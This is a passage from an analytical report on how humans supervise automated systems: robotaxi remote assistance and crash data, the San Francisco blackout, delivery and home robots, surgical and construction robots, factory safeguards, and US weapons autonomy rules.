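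The experiments can't fully test Elish's claim that the operator absorbs blame that belongs to the designers and the manufacturer, because participants didn't rate either of them. Earlier research that Dawtry and Callan cite found that automation made people blame a car's driver less and its manufacturer more. The public may therefore be more willing to blame companies than the Arizona prosecutors were.

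Supporters of human control can reply that redress is possible when a named person is responsible. That person can explain what happened, answer in court and lose a licence. Punishing a machine that feels nothing would not compensate or deter anyone. Without someone in charge, a company might also claim that the accident was nobody's fault.

This is a good reason to make somebody answerable, but it needn't be the operator. A safety driver usually can't pay much compensation or change the software. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, years before the criminal case against Vasquez ended, and Cruise settled with the woman its taxi dragged although there was no driver to blame. An executive with the power to take the whole fleet off the road could also answer for an accident, and would have a personal reason to find out whether the operators could do their job.

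## Robots on roads and pavements

Road traffic now offers the largest natural comparison of partial and full automation, because some companies running automated vehicles on public streets keep a driver responsible for the car and others have removed the driver. Crash investigators learn a great deal about individual crashes, but seldom how many miles similar vehicles drove without one. The companies know their mileage, and some publish it. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of car use different roads and the companies choose which figures to release.

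### Two ways to automate a car

A car with driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates while the person in the driver's seat remains responsible. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) proposed that taxi firms using such cars tell passengers that the driver must monitor the car continuously and be ready to take control at any time. The driver is therefore on the loop for the whole journey. A driverless taxi drives itself with nobody aboard supervising it, and contacts remote staff when advice would help.

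Google tried driver assistance first. In 2012 it let employees from outside the project use cars that drove themselves on motorways. The employees promised in writing to pay attention and knew that cameras were recording them. One still turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a phone charger. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, told reporters in 2017 that others had napped or put on make-up. He said that drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of their surroundings. Google dropped the feature and concentrated on cars that would never need a passenger to take the wheel.

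Google published anecdotes rather than counts, and Waymo now sells driverless rides, so it benefits if people distrust cars that need human supervision. But the anecdotes are easy to believe, because Uber later caught 18 of its test operators breaking its phone rule even though they were being paid to do the job.

### How a car asks for help

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can offer information and advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers a request from a lorry, the lorry still has to stay safe, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

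Waymo's reply gives the fullest description of a request:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently go on.
2. Software assigns the request to a free worker with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The worker reviews the scene and answers, or suggests a path round the obstacle.
4. Meanwhile the car remains in charge of the driving. In the vast majority of cases it settles the question before the worker has answered.
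5. If it still needs the answer, the car checks it against what its sensors detect, then follows it, delays or rejects it.
6. The worker goes back into a pool and waits for a request from any other car.

The exchange takes seconds on average. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker suggested a path, but the car had detected a cyclist about to enter it and waited. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room. The worker then proposed that it merge again, and it drove on.

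Other companies use similar methods. Workers at Zoox, a robotaxi company, can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see its planned actions. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, workers also approve actions the vehicle proposes that fall outside its pre-approved behaviour.

Waymo's staff do not watch a car between its requests for help. This avoids having to keep people alert through hours of uneventful driving, but it works only if the car detects that it needs help. In 2023, a Cruise taxi misinterpreted a collision and moved off without requesting help.

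All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, casts doubt on this, citing a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

The case shows that step 5 protects better against bad suggestions about movement than against wrong facts. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question that its own software couldn't resolve.

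### Remote driving

Tesla's reply to Markey describes a limited form of remote driving. Its staff normally give advice, change the route or nudge the car a short distance. If everything else fails, they can take direct control of a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and drive it at up to 10. Tesla allows this so that a worker can move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it.

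If a Waymo car has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to creep forward at 2 miles an hour with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had not used this tool outside training.

Low speed limits make sense for remote driving because the connection has a delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and nearly 9 metres at 65. The delay matters far less if the worker only answers a question about a closed road, provided the car keeps checking for traffic itself.

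### Who answers

The replies to Markey, and his staff's follow-up questions, show how differently the companies have arranged this work.

| Company | Where the workers are | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Only with the 2 mph tool | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
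| Aurora | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | No | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

About half of Waymo's workers are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office considers this a risk because they have not passed an American driving test. Waymo replied that it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate and gives collisions and other complex events only to its most experienced team, which is entirely in the United States. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that the workers assist rather than drive.

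Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks, while Tesla's staff typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat, with a lunch break and two shorter breaks.

Every company refused to disclose how often its staff help. May Mobility argued that such numbers aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called them trade secrets, along with its ratio of workers to cars, but the ratio can be estimated from its letter. Waymo had about 70 workers on duty at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 per worker. The number on the road per worker would be lower, since some cars are always charging or parked.

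The same letter also lets us calculate the most help the cars could be getting. Waymo provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour. Seventy people working without a pause could give those trips 4,200 minutes of attention an hour, which is at most about one minute and 45 seconds for the average trip. A safety driver would supervise the entire trip. Waymo's cars are still partially automatic, but they use only a small fraction of the human attention that driver assistance requires.

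### Removing the safety monitor

Tesla sells driver assistance to car owners and also runs taxis. When its taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car as a safety monitor. In January 2026, Tesla began to offer some rides without one. In *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, Bonk (2026) reports that, after slow progress, the fleet appeared by August to be operating without supervision.

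Tesla's letter to Markey describes the Austin service as "fully autonomous" since June 2025, including the months when it still had monitors. Removing them was a bigger change than this label suggests, because a monitor can notice a mistake that the software has missed. Tesla's remote staff connect only when its software assigns them a request, so they normally see a car only after the car or a passenger has asked for help.

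Avride, another robotaxi company, still used safety drivers in late 2026. Its cars had given more than 100,000 rides in Dallas through Uber, and it planned to run without drivers in 2027. Koetsier (2026), in *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you’ve never heard of*, discusses with Avride's chief commercial officer, Sergei Kirillov, why the business isn't viable until the safety drivers are removed. A company that pays someone to sit in every car has all the labour costs of an ordinary taxi firm, plus the cost of the sensors. Kirillov also said that riders almost never decline a ride when Uber matches them with an autonomous car. They may accept partly because somebody is still in the driver's seat.

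These companies kept a person aboard as a temporary safeguard during testing, and the cost gave them a strong reason to stop. Far more people in the European survey were comfortable with an operator in the vehicle than with a remote one, so Tesla would have had little reason to hurry to remove the person if the main purpose had been to ease public fear.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo and Tesla both publish figures suggesting that their cars crash about a tenth as often as ordinary ones, but the two claims are much less similar than they look. Tesla's figures come from its safety report for the third quarter of 2024.

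| | Waymo, no driver | Tesla Autopilot, driver responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Who calculated it | Waymo | Tesla |
| What counts as a crash | Serious injury or worse | An airbag or similar restraint deploys |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same areas | All driving in the United States |
| Result | 90% fewer crashes over 127 million miles | One per 7.08 million miles, against one per 670,000 |

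Tesla's comparison is the weaker of the two. People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The national figure also includes many crashes too mild to set off an airbag. Teslas without Autopilot had one crash per 1.29 million miles, about half the national rate, so the cars, their owners or the way Tesla counts crashes must explain part of the gap. Drivers can also switch Autopilot off before a difficult stretch, and any crash more than five seconds later counts as ordinary driving.

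Independent evidence for driver assistance is less encouraging. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research organisation, studied partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars. It found little evidence that the systems prevented crashes, and described them as a convenience rather than a safety feature. This fits the experiments in which automation often left people less ready to intervene.

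Waymo's comparison uses the same areas and the same severity of injury for its cars and for human drivers, and a 90 percent reduction is too large to be explained by small differences in method. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers. Claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they measure something slightly different from crashes.

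The record is still too short to compare deaths. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, so 127 million miles of average driving would lead to only one or two deaths. The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Including them is fair when asking whether the taxis would make a city safer, but the comparison doesn't show that the taxis drive better than a sober, careful person.

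Waymo's figures show that a car can have a very good injury record with nobody watching it continuously, so constant human supervision can't be a requirement for safety on those roads. They don't show that removing the driver made the cars safer. Waymo's cars carry more sensors than most private cars, have fleet mechanics to maintain them, and drive only in areas the company has chosen. Their record also includes whatever the remote workers contributed. A test of human control would need to compare the same car on the same streets with and without a supervisor.

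### The San Francisco power cut

Injury statistics leave out some kinds of harm. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked streets without hitting anyone.

In most requests for help, the car keeps working on the problem while it waits. The cars that asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights stood still until a worker answered. Waymo says workers usually answer promptly.

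Traffic lights began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. Waymo started to recall some at about 3 p.m., but only because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level and the workers fell behind. Waymo suspended its taxi service at 5.55 p.m. and worked faster to park the cars or bring them back.

Officials had trouble finding out how many cars had stopped. Waymo first declined to release the number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo published the figures in its filing to the commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

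The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes the same event as more than 1,500 robotaxis stalling, but this seems to confuse stops with cars, since there were nearly two stops for each car in the area. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, a share that matches SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals.

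A few badly placed cars caused most of the harm. SFCTA reports that at least three directly hindered the emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had to phone Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. The company complied, but city officials told a hearing in March that they had once waited almost an hour for it to respond.

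The stopped cars were not fully safe, because a car blocking a fire engine causes harm even if its own passengers are safe. Driver assistance has an advantage here, because the driver supervising the car can see the fire engine and pull over without queuing behind requests from other cars. Waymo's 829 cars shared a pool of workers with its fleets in other cities. Human drivers would not have kept the city moving normally, though. Congestion was so bad that police had to direct traffic by hand, and the railways also cut back their services.

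Besides giving its cars more information about power cuts, Waymo has set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so that managers can act sooner. At the March hearing, it described more training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline but declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

### Delivery robots

Delivery-robot companies face the same choice with slower and lighter machines. The 99.2 percent figure for Baemin's robots in Seoul comes from a company announcement, not a study. Baemin's operator, Woowa Brothers, released it on 2 December 2026, and Lee reported it that day. Rojas repeated the figure under a headline about remote staff steering the robots through every crosswalk, but Lee's report does not include that claim.

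Arithmetic also makes the headline unlikely. On a hypothetical round trip of 3 kilometres, 0.8 percent is 24 metres. That is about enough to cross one wide road, and such a trip through a busy district would normally involve several crossings. But those 24 metres could include the most dangerous part of the journey. The percentage also leaves out waiting, because a robot stuck for ten minutes adds nothing to its distance.

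Steering the robots for all of the remaining 56 kilometres a month would take a worker 28 hours at a cautious 2 kilometres an hour. Ko (2026), in *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*, gives the newest model's top speed as 15 kilometres an hour, at which the same distance would take less than four hours. Someone has to be available whenever the service is running, which is 14 hours a day, or about 420 hours a month. Steering would therefore fill between 1 and 7 percent of one operator's time on duty, and Woowa would be paying the operator mostly to be available.

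Woowa needs two or three full-time employees to cover 420 hours a month, whether its robots need help with 0.8 percent of the distance or 0.1 percent. Reducing that share below 0.8 percent would therefore save almost nothing in a fleet of twenty, unless Woowa could do without an operator altogether.

Each operator supervised two or three robots at the launch in February 2025 and 10 or more by April 2026, according to 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*, a Korean report on the same announcement. Woowa credits a change in its monitoring system. Operators used to watch every robot on a screen, but now they receive a task only when a robot needs them.

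The company's other figures support this explanation. Monthly distance has grown about 125-fold since launch, the average order involves 17 percent more travel, and interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth. The total number of interventions must therefore have risen:

125 / (1.17 × 8) ≈ 13

One operator now handles about 13 times as many interventions as the two who would have been needed for the first four robots. The estimate is rough, especially if the service ran for only part of its first month, but it suggests that the company saved labour mainly by ending constant monitoring rather than by reducing the total help the robots need.

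Supervising twenty robots is also less demanding for one operator than it sounds. Seven thousand kilometres a month is about 12 kilometres a day for each robot. If a robot averages 5 kilometres an hour, it moves for less than two and a half of its 14 hours, so only three or four of the twenty would be moving at a typical moment, with more out at mealtimes. A busier fleet with equally good robots would need more operators.

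Staffing will matter more if the service grows. Kim Byung-oh, who runs Woowa's robotics laboratory, told 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, that he expects the business to make enough money once it can run 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide. At the present ratio, that would require 100 to 150 operators on duty at once. Halving interventions could then reduce the number of operators needed on each shift by dozens, which helps explain why Kim describes the work on the last 1 percent as a continuing fight.

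None of these figures measures safety. The share of distance travelled without intervention measures how well a robot manages without help, and it would still rise if the robot bumped into somebody and no operator noticed.

Serve Robotics now has more than 2,000 robots. Rojas reports that the company's new navigation software cut supervisors' interventions by a third in its early rollout and made the robots more than 50 percent faster in difficult, crowded places. If interventions take as long as before, each supervisor could look after up to one and a half times as many robots. But a robot moving 50 percent faster also travels 50 percent further before a supervisor can react, and crowded places have more people it could hit.

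## Robots in homes, hospitals and worksites

Robots in homes, hospitals and worksites have to grip, cut and drill, which takes more skill than a delivery robot needs to get from a restaurant to a customer without touching anything. They also can't always make themselves safe by stopping. A robot that stops while holding a full pan or an artery may do more harm than one that continues.

### Homes

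In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced a soft-bodied humanoid that 1X, a California robotics company, would sell for $20,000 or offer for $499 a month. They wrote that NEO would open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights by itself from the first day. If NEO didn't know how to do a chore, the owner could book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it.

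1X's product page, *NEO*, says an Expert can "remotely supervise its actions", which understates the Expert's role. According to Fortune (2026), the employee wears a virtual-reality headset and teleoperates the robot, controlling its body and cameras, and NEO did none of the tasks in a Wall Street Journal test by itself. The launch announcement lists folding laundry among the jobs NEO does on command, while the product page uses laundry as its example of a job for an Expert. The Jerusalem Post reports that Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, admitted that remote operators would do most of the work at first. According to OODA Loop, 1X planned to deliver NEO by the end of 2026 but had not specified which functions would work without help at launch.

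The most direct explanation for the operator is that home robots can't yet do most housework. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla attributed the delay to its humanoid's hands, durability and AI. Figure, another American maker, reported a 56 percent success rate in 30 homes that were new to its robot, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

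Steering also produces training data. While an operator unloads a dishwasher through the headset, the robot records its camera images and the movements of its arms and fingers. Engineers then train a model to produce similar movements when it receives similar images. When the robot tries the chore alone and makes a mistake, the operator can take over, and the correction becomes another example. Because models need a great many examples, operators may repeat one task all day. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot to pour the same cup of coffee. If each cup took two minutes, he would record 240 examples a day.

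Real homes are more varied than a training kitchen. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, rents out a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour. A customer told De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, that it did a solid job, although a person was controlling it remotely. Tau has to pay for the operator, transport and maintenance out of that $30, which can't leave much profit. In the Russian report *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей*, Antipov (2026) says Tau offers the service to train models.

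If operators are there mainly to provide training data, their role could shrink for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Figure's success rate was only 9 percent before it first trained its model on video of people, which can be recorded without anyone steering a robot. 1X later announced software that lets NEO attempt a task without prior examples. The software generates images of the robot doing the task, and a second model converts them into movements. 1X's examples include packing a lunch box, which is much easier than cleaning a bathroom.

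An opinion article in The Robot Report argues that 1X should do the opposite and sell remote labour, letting people work through robots in homes, hotels and care facilities. The $499 monthly subscription would not pay for much of this. If an operator cost a hypothetical $15 an hour, it would cover about 33 hours a month, with nothing left for the robot.

None of these explanations involves the owner's fear of an unsupervised machine, and the operator creates a new worry because a stranger can see into the owner's home. 1X lets owners decide when an operator may take control, set areas the robot must not enter, and blur people in the video. Owners can also opt out of some data collection, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, and 1X describes teleoperation as a short-term plan. But Børnich told reporters that the robot works better for owners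 who share more data, and acknowledged that a security breach is always possible. Tau's customers have less choice. Antipov reports that they can't turn off the recording during a cleaning.

TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports an informal poll of the site's WhatsApp followers. Of 870 people, 47 percent liked the idea of a housekeeping robot but were unsure about one that learns from data in their home. Another 39 percent called that awful and a total breach of privacy, and fewer than 6 percent were happy with the training. The question mentioned both remote control and data collection, so the poll can't show which bothered people more. Followers who cared strongly were also more likely to answer.

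Owners can avoid having a stranger steer NEO by steering it themselves with an app and a headset. People in the household-robot study wanted this kind of control for the riskiest chores. But owners would then spend their own time on housework they bought the robot to do.

Buyers can't easily tell from makers' videos how much a robot does alone. Token Runner checked ten videos in October 2026. Figure stated in three that its robot was autonomous, and AGIBOT, a Chinese maker, partly labelled one. Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH didn't say in their five videos whether the robots were autonomous. Token Runner couldn't check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. No maker stated that a person was steering. The sample is small, and the robots in the unlabelled videos may have been acting alone. The reviewer Marques Brownlee found that 1X had labelled two scenes in its launch video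 as autonomous, in which NEO gets the door and puts away dishes. Viewers who mistake a steered robot for an automatic one may be impressed or frightened by abilities it doesn't have, and that mistake may affect their answers to surveys about robots.

Token Runner also reports that the chief executive of Zeroth, another robot maker, expects teleoperation in the home to be necessary for safety. Steering at least keeps the operator busy, which avoids the problem of fading attention. But experiments on worksite robots give some reason to doubt that operators steer well enough.

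### Hospitals

The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive's da Vinci, works much like Goertz's master and slave arms. The surgeon sits at a console near the patient, looks at a magnified three-dimensional image and moves two hand controls. Instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale, and the system filters out hand tremor. The instruments stop following the hand controls if the surgeon's head leaves the viewer.

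Most surgical robots leave the decisions to the surgeon. In a 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, Audrey Lee and colleagues used a five-level scale of autonomy to classify the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | Share of robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists while the surgeon stays in control | 86% |
| 2 | Carries out a specific task that the surgeon sets | 8% |
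| 3 | Works out a plan and carries it out after the surgeon approves | 6% |
| 4 and 5 | Makes most or all decisions itself | 0% |

These shares count models, not operations, so they don't show how many patients each kind of robot treats.

Much of this pattern reflects what robots are able to do. Robots have milled bone from a plan since the 1990s, because a surgeon can scan the bone beforehand and clamp it in place. Soft tissue stretches, bleeds and moves as the patient breathes, so a plan based on a scan goes out of date as soon as somebody pulls on it. A robot that operates on soft tissue has to identify what is in view and change its plan as it works, which no cleared robot did on its own at the time of the review.

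Liability also gives manufacturers a reason to leave the choice of each cut to the surgeon, even once a robot can make it. A surgeon who controls every movement is responsible for a wrong cut, much as with a scalpel, but if the robot chose the cut, its manufacturer would probably be responsible. Patients' fear may be another reason, though the 29-country survey didn't measure how much a surgeon's involvement would ease it.

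In July 2025 a team led by Axel Krieger at Johns Hopkins University reported a robot that could do part of an operation on soft tissue by itself. The robot learned from recordings of surgeons operating on pig organs, with captions describing each step. As with the home robots, the training data came from people steering the machines. One part of the software uses video to choose the next step and issues an instruction in words, such as one to grip the gallbladder. A second part turns the words into movements. If the first part detects that a movement is going wrong, it issues a correction, also in words.

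The team tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Each operation had 17 steps, which included finding the duct and the artery, placing six clips on them and cutting between the clips. The robot completed all eight operations without human help, correcting itself about six times per operation on average. It was slower than an expert surgeon, but its results were comparable.

All eight attempts succeeded, but eight is a small sample. A robot that failed 31 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding all eight times. To show with the usual 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the team would need about 300 operations without a failure. The organs also didn't bleed or move with breathing, and the robot did only one phase of the operation.

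The six corrections would make it harder for a surgeon to supervise such a robot. In each operation the surgeon would see the robot start to go wrong about six times and, if these trials are typical, correct itself every time. Intervening at the first sign of trouble would mostly interrupt corrections that were about to work, but a surgeon who learned to wait might wait too long when a correction failed.

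### Building sites and a quarry

Drilling a hole on a building site requires both a decision about where to drill and a steady, precise movement, so a person and a robot can divide the work. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, built a two-armed robot that installs brackets on the outside walls of buildings. In its shared mode, a person in a virtual-reality headset chooses the target and moves the drill close to it. The robot then measures the wall's angle with a depth camera, lines up the drill and makes the hole.

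In laboratory tests on a concrete plate, they compared this mode with full teleoperation and with a fixed automatic program. Ten people who had never steered a robot through a headset each did every task ten times in each of the two human-operated modes, and the automatic program ran each task 100 times.

| Task | Person steers throughout | Person and robot share the work | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
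| Drilling a hole | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Driving a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |

The robot did best alone in all three tasks. It was also fastest, taking 15 seconds for a successful hole, compared with 39 seconds in the shared mode and 93 seconds under teleoperation. But sharing the work was easier for the operators, who rated the workload of drilling at 32.9 out of 100, compared with 61.7 when they steered throughout.

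Building sites are less orderly than laboratories, so Chen and colleagues repeated the drilling with poor light, hidden targets and objects moving through the workspace. They did not repeat the full teleoperation under these conditions.

| Condition | Person and robot share the work | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 96% |
| A quarter of the view blocked | 81% | 91% |
| Dim light | 80% | 75% |
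| Changing coloured light | 76% | 63% |
| Half of the view blocked | 77% | 56% |
| Three quarters of the view blocked | 73% | 33% |
| Other objects moving nearby | 74% | 42% |

Involving a person lowered the success rate in good conditions but kept it from collapsing in bad ones, because the person could help by finding the target again, correcting the drill's position or telling the robot to retry. A builder choosing between the two modes would need to know how often conditions are bad. Suppose each hole is either normal or has three quarters of the view blocked, and let b be the share of blocked holes. The shared mode succeeds more often when:

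40 × b > 14 × (1 − b)

The mode with a person in control leads by 40 percentage points when the view is blocked and trails by 14 in normal conditions, so the two modes are equal when the view is blocked for about 26 percent of the holes. If the only problem is dim light, where the lead is 5 points, about 74 percent of the holes would have to be dimly lit before the person was worth having on this measure.

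It might be better to let the robot drill alone and alert a person when it can't recognise the target. The automatic program already rejects a target if its image-recognition software is less than 85 percent confident, so it could send the alert then. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. Their automatic program also couldn't replan, so the results probably understate what a more capable robot could do alone. They counted any measurable hole as a success if the drill didn't jam, trigger a safety stop or run out of time. The average successful hole was 15 millimetres from its mark in the automatic mode and 23 in the shared mode, which could be too far off for a bracket with four screws.

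In a further experiment, which steps a person controlled mattered more than how many. Drilling was divided into five steps. Success fell from 96 percent to 92 when a person chose the target, and to 88 when they also moved the drill towards it. When they took over the fine alignment too, success fell to 72 percent, and the average tilt of the drill rose from 3 degrees to 12. In the main experiment, people also controlled three of the five steps, but the third was pulling the drill out, and the tilt was only about 2 degrees. Calling both arrangements "60 percent human" would hide this difference. Operators in the main experiment were also freer to recover from mistakes, which may account for some of the gap in success.

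The robot's emergency stop overrode every other command. Next came limits on force, speed and the area in which the arms could move, then the operator's commands, and last the automatic program. The operator could therefore overrule the robot's plan but couldn't exceed those limits. Chen and colleagues recorded no unintended collisions. They present human control as an answer to unpredictable sites and unreliable software, so ability is again the reason for the operator's role.

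Exploration robots can work alone for longer because they have more space and fewer things to touch. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, tested a robot team in a snowy Swiss quarry that stood in for the moon. The system has three levels of control. At the mission level, each robot picks its next target from a shared map according to its abilities and the other robots' plans. At the task level, the operator can send a robot to a particular place or stop it from doing something. At the driver level, the operator steers it directly. The robots stay at the highest level that works, and the operator drops a robot to a lower one when that robot needs help.

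Water damage disabled one of the five robots before the final 40-minute mission. The other four completed 82.3 percent of their tasks. The robots worked or planned by themselves for 86 percent of the time that Oberacker and colleagues counted, and the operator steered or repaired them for the other 14 percent.

Some robots needed much more help than others. The operator steered one walking robot for only 0.1 percent of the mission and another, which needed careful positioning before each measurement, for 12.4 percent. A third had a software and network fault that stopped its automatic behaviour, so the operator steered it for 17 percent of the mission and used it as a mobile camera while trying to fix the problem. If the operator had not been able to steer it, the robot would have been useless until somebody repaired it.

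The operator was busy for 78.2 percent of the mission:

- 31.4 percent went on steering;
- 27.3 percent went on active monitoring;
- 19.5 percent went on troubleshooting.

Oberacker and colleagues describe this as limited intervention, but it is above the 70 percent at which operators did worse in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. The simple fan-out formula is also too generous. If each robot needs attention 14 percent of the time, the formula predicts that one person can handle about seven robots (1 / 0.14), but this operator had little time to spare with four. The formula leaves out monitoring, which took over a quarter of the operator's time, partly because the robot that detected rocks automatically was damaged and the operator had to mark targets by hand. Geologists at a second station also chose the exact spots to measure, so the phrase "a single operator" understates how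 much human judgement the team relied on.

Ability and distance also explain the human role here. Sheridan's group knew that signal delay makes it impractical to steer a robot's every movement on the moon, and no one lives there who might fear the robot.

### Factories

Factory robots are the clearest evidence that people will accept powerful machines that nobody watches. Since 2001, the Japanese manufacturer FANUC has run a factory where robots build other robots unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time. The machines are strong enough to kill, and many cannot recognise a person, so engineers make them safe mainly by keeping people out of reach.

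A fence round the robot has a gate with a switch that cuts the robot's power or stops it when the gate opens. Where workers need to pass parts in and out, engineers can replace a section of the fence with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when something breaks one. The curtain has to be far enough away for the robot to stop before a person reaches it:

minimum distance = approach speed × stopping time + a safety allowance

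Engineers commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. If the robot and its controls need half a second to stop, the light curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus an allowance. The robot then stops without anyone having to notice the person or decide anything. Engineers face a similar timing problem when a person has to take over from an automatic system, but they can measure a machine's stopping time in advance, and boredom doesn't slow its response.

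Technicians sometimes have to go inside the fence while the robot can still move, for instance to teach it a new path. They carry a three-position enabling switch. The robot moves only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position, and stops if they let go or squeeze harder, because a frightened person may do either. The robot normally runs at a reduced speed, often no more than 25 centimetres a second. The construction robot had a simpler version, a grip button that the operator had to hold down for the arm to follow their hand.

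An emergency stop is the weakest of these protections because somebody has to see the danger, reach the button and press it. Once pressed, the construction robot's stop took about 120 milliseconds to respond. In that time, an arm moving at its teleoperation limit of 15 centimetres a second would travel 1.8 centimetres. If a worker took one second to react, the arm would travel another 15 centimetres. Factories use the button as a backup to fences and automatic stops, so nobody has to stand beside the machine and watch it all the time.

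These protections fail most often when people have a reason to get close. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 deaths involving robots at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots were involved in 83 percent of them. In 78 percent, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. The number is small for 26 years, but Layne found the cases by searching for keywords in accident records and could have missed some. Calculating the risk per robot would also require knowing how many robots there were and how much time people spent near them.

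A fence can't separate a home robot from people, because it does chores in the rooms they use, so makers have to limit the robot itself. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and has a padded body and covered joints. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that it can't pick up anything hot, sharp or too heavy. These limits rule out much of the cooking, but a light robot that isn't carrying a knife can do less damage when its software or operator makes a mistake.

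## Rules that require a human

In most of the cases so far, a maker or an owner decided what the human would do. Governments have begun to write such duties into law for weapons, industrial machines and cars. These rules are good evidence of what lawmakers expect from a supervisor, but they rarely explain how a person should meet those expectations.

### Three kinds of weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether a human or the machine selects the target, regardless of the machine's sophistication.

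| Category | What the weapon does once active | Needs approval from senior officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, while an operator can step in and stop it | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Selects and engages targets with no further input | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

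The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these categories to a human in, on and out of the loop. A human can count as "in the loop" even without being able to stop the weapon after launch. For example, a "fire and forget" missile that nobody can call back is semi-autonomous if the operator chose its target before launch. The choice must also be specific, such as a particular formation of tanks. A missile sent to find any tank of a certain model would be autonomous, because choosing a model doesn't count as selecting a target group.

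Where the directive requires senior approval, three officials must agree before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against very fast or very large attacks. These weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, guarding a base against missiles, seems to qualify.

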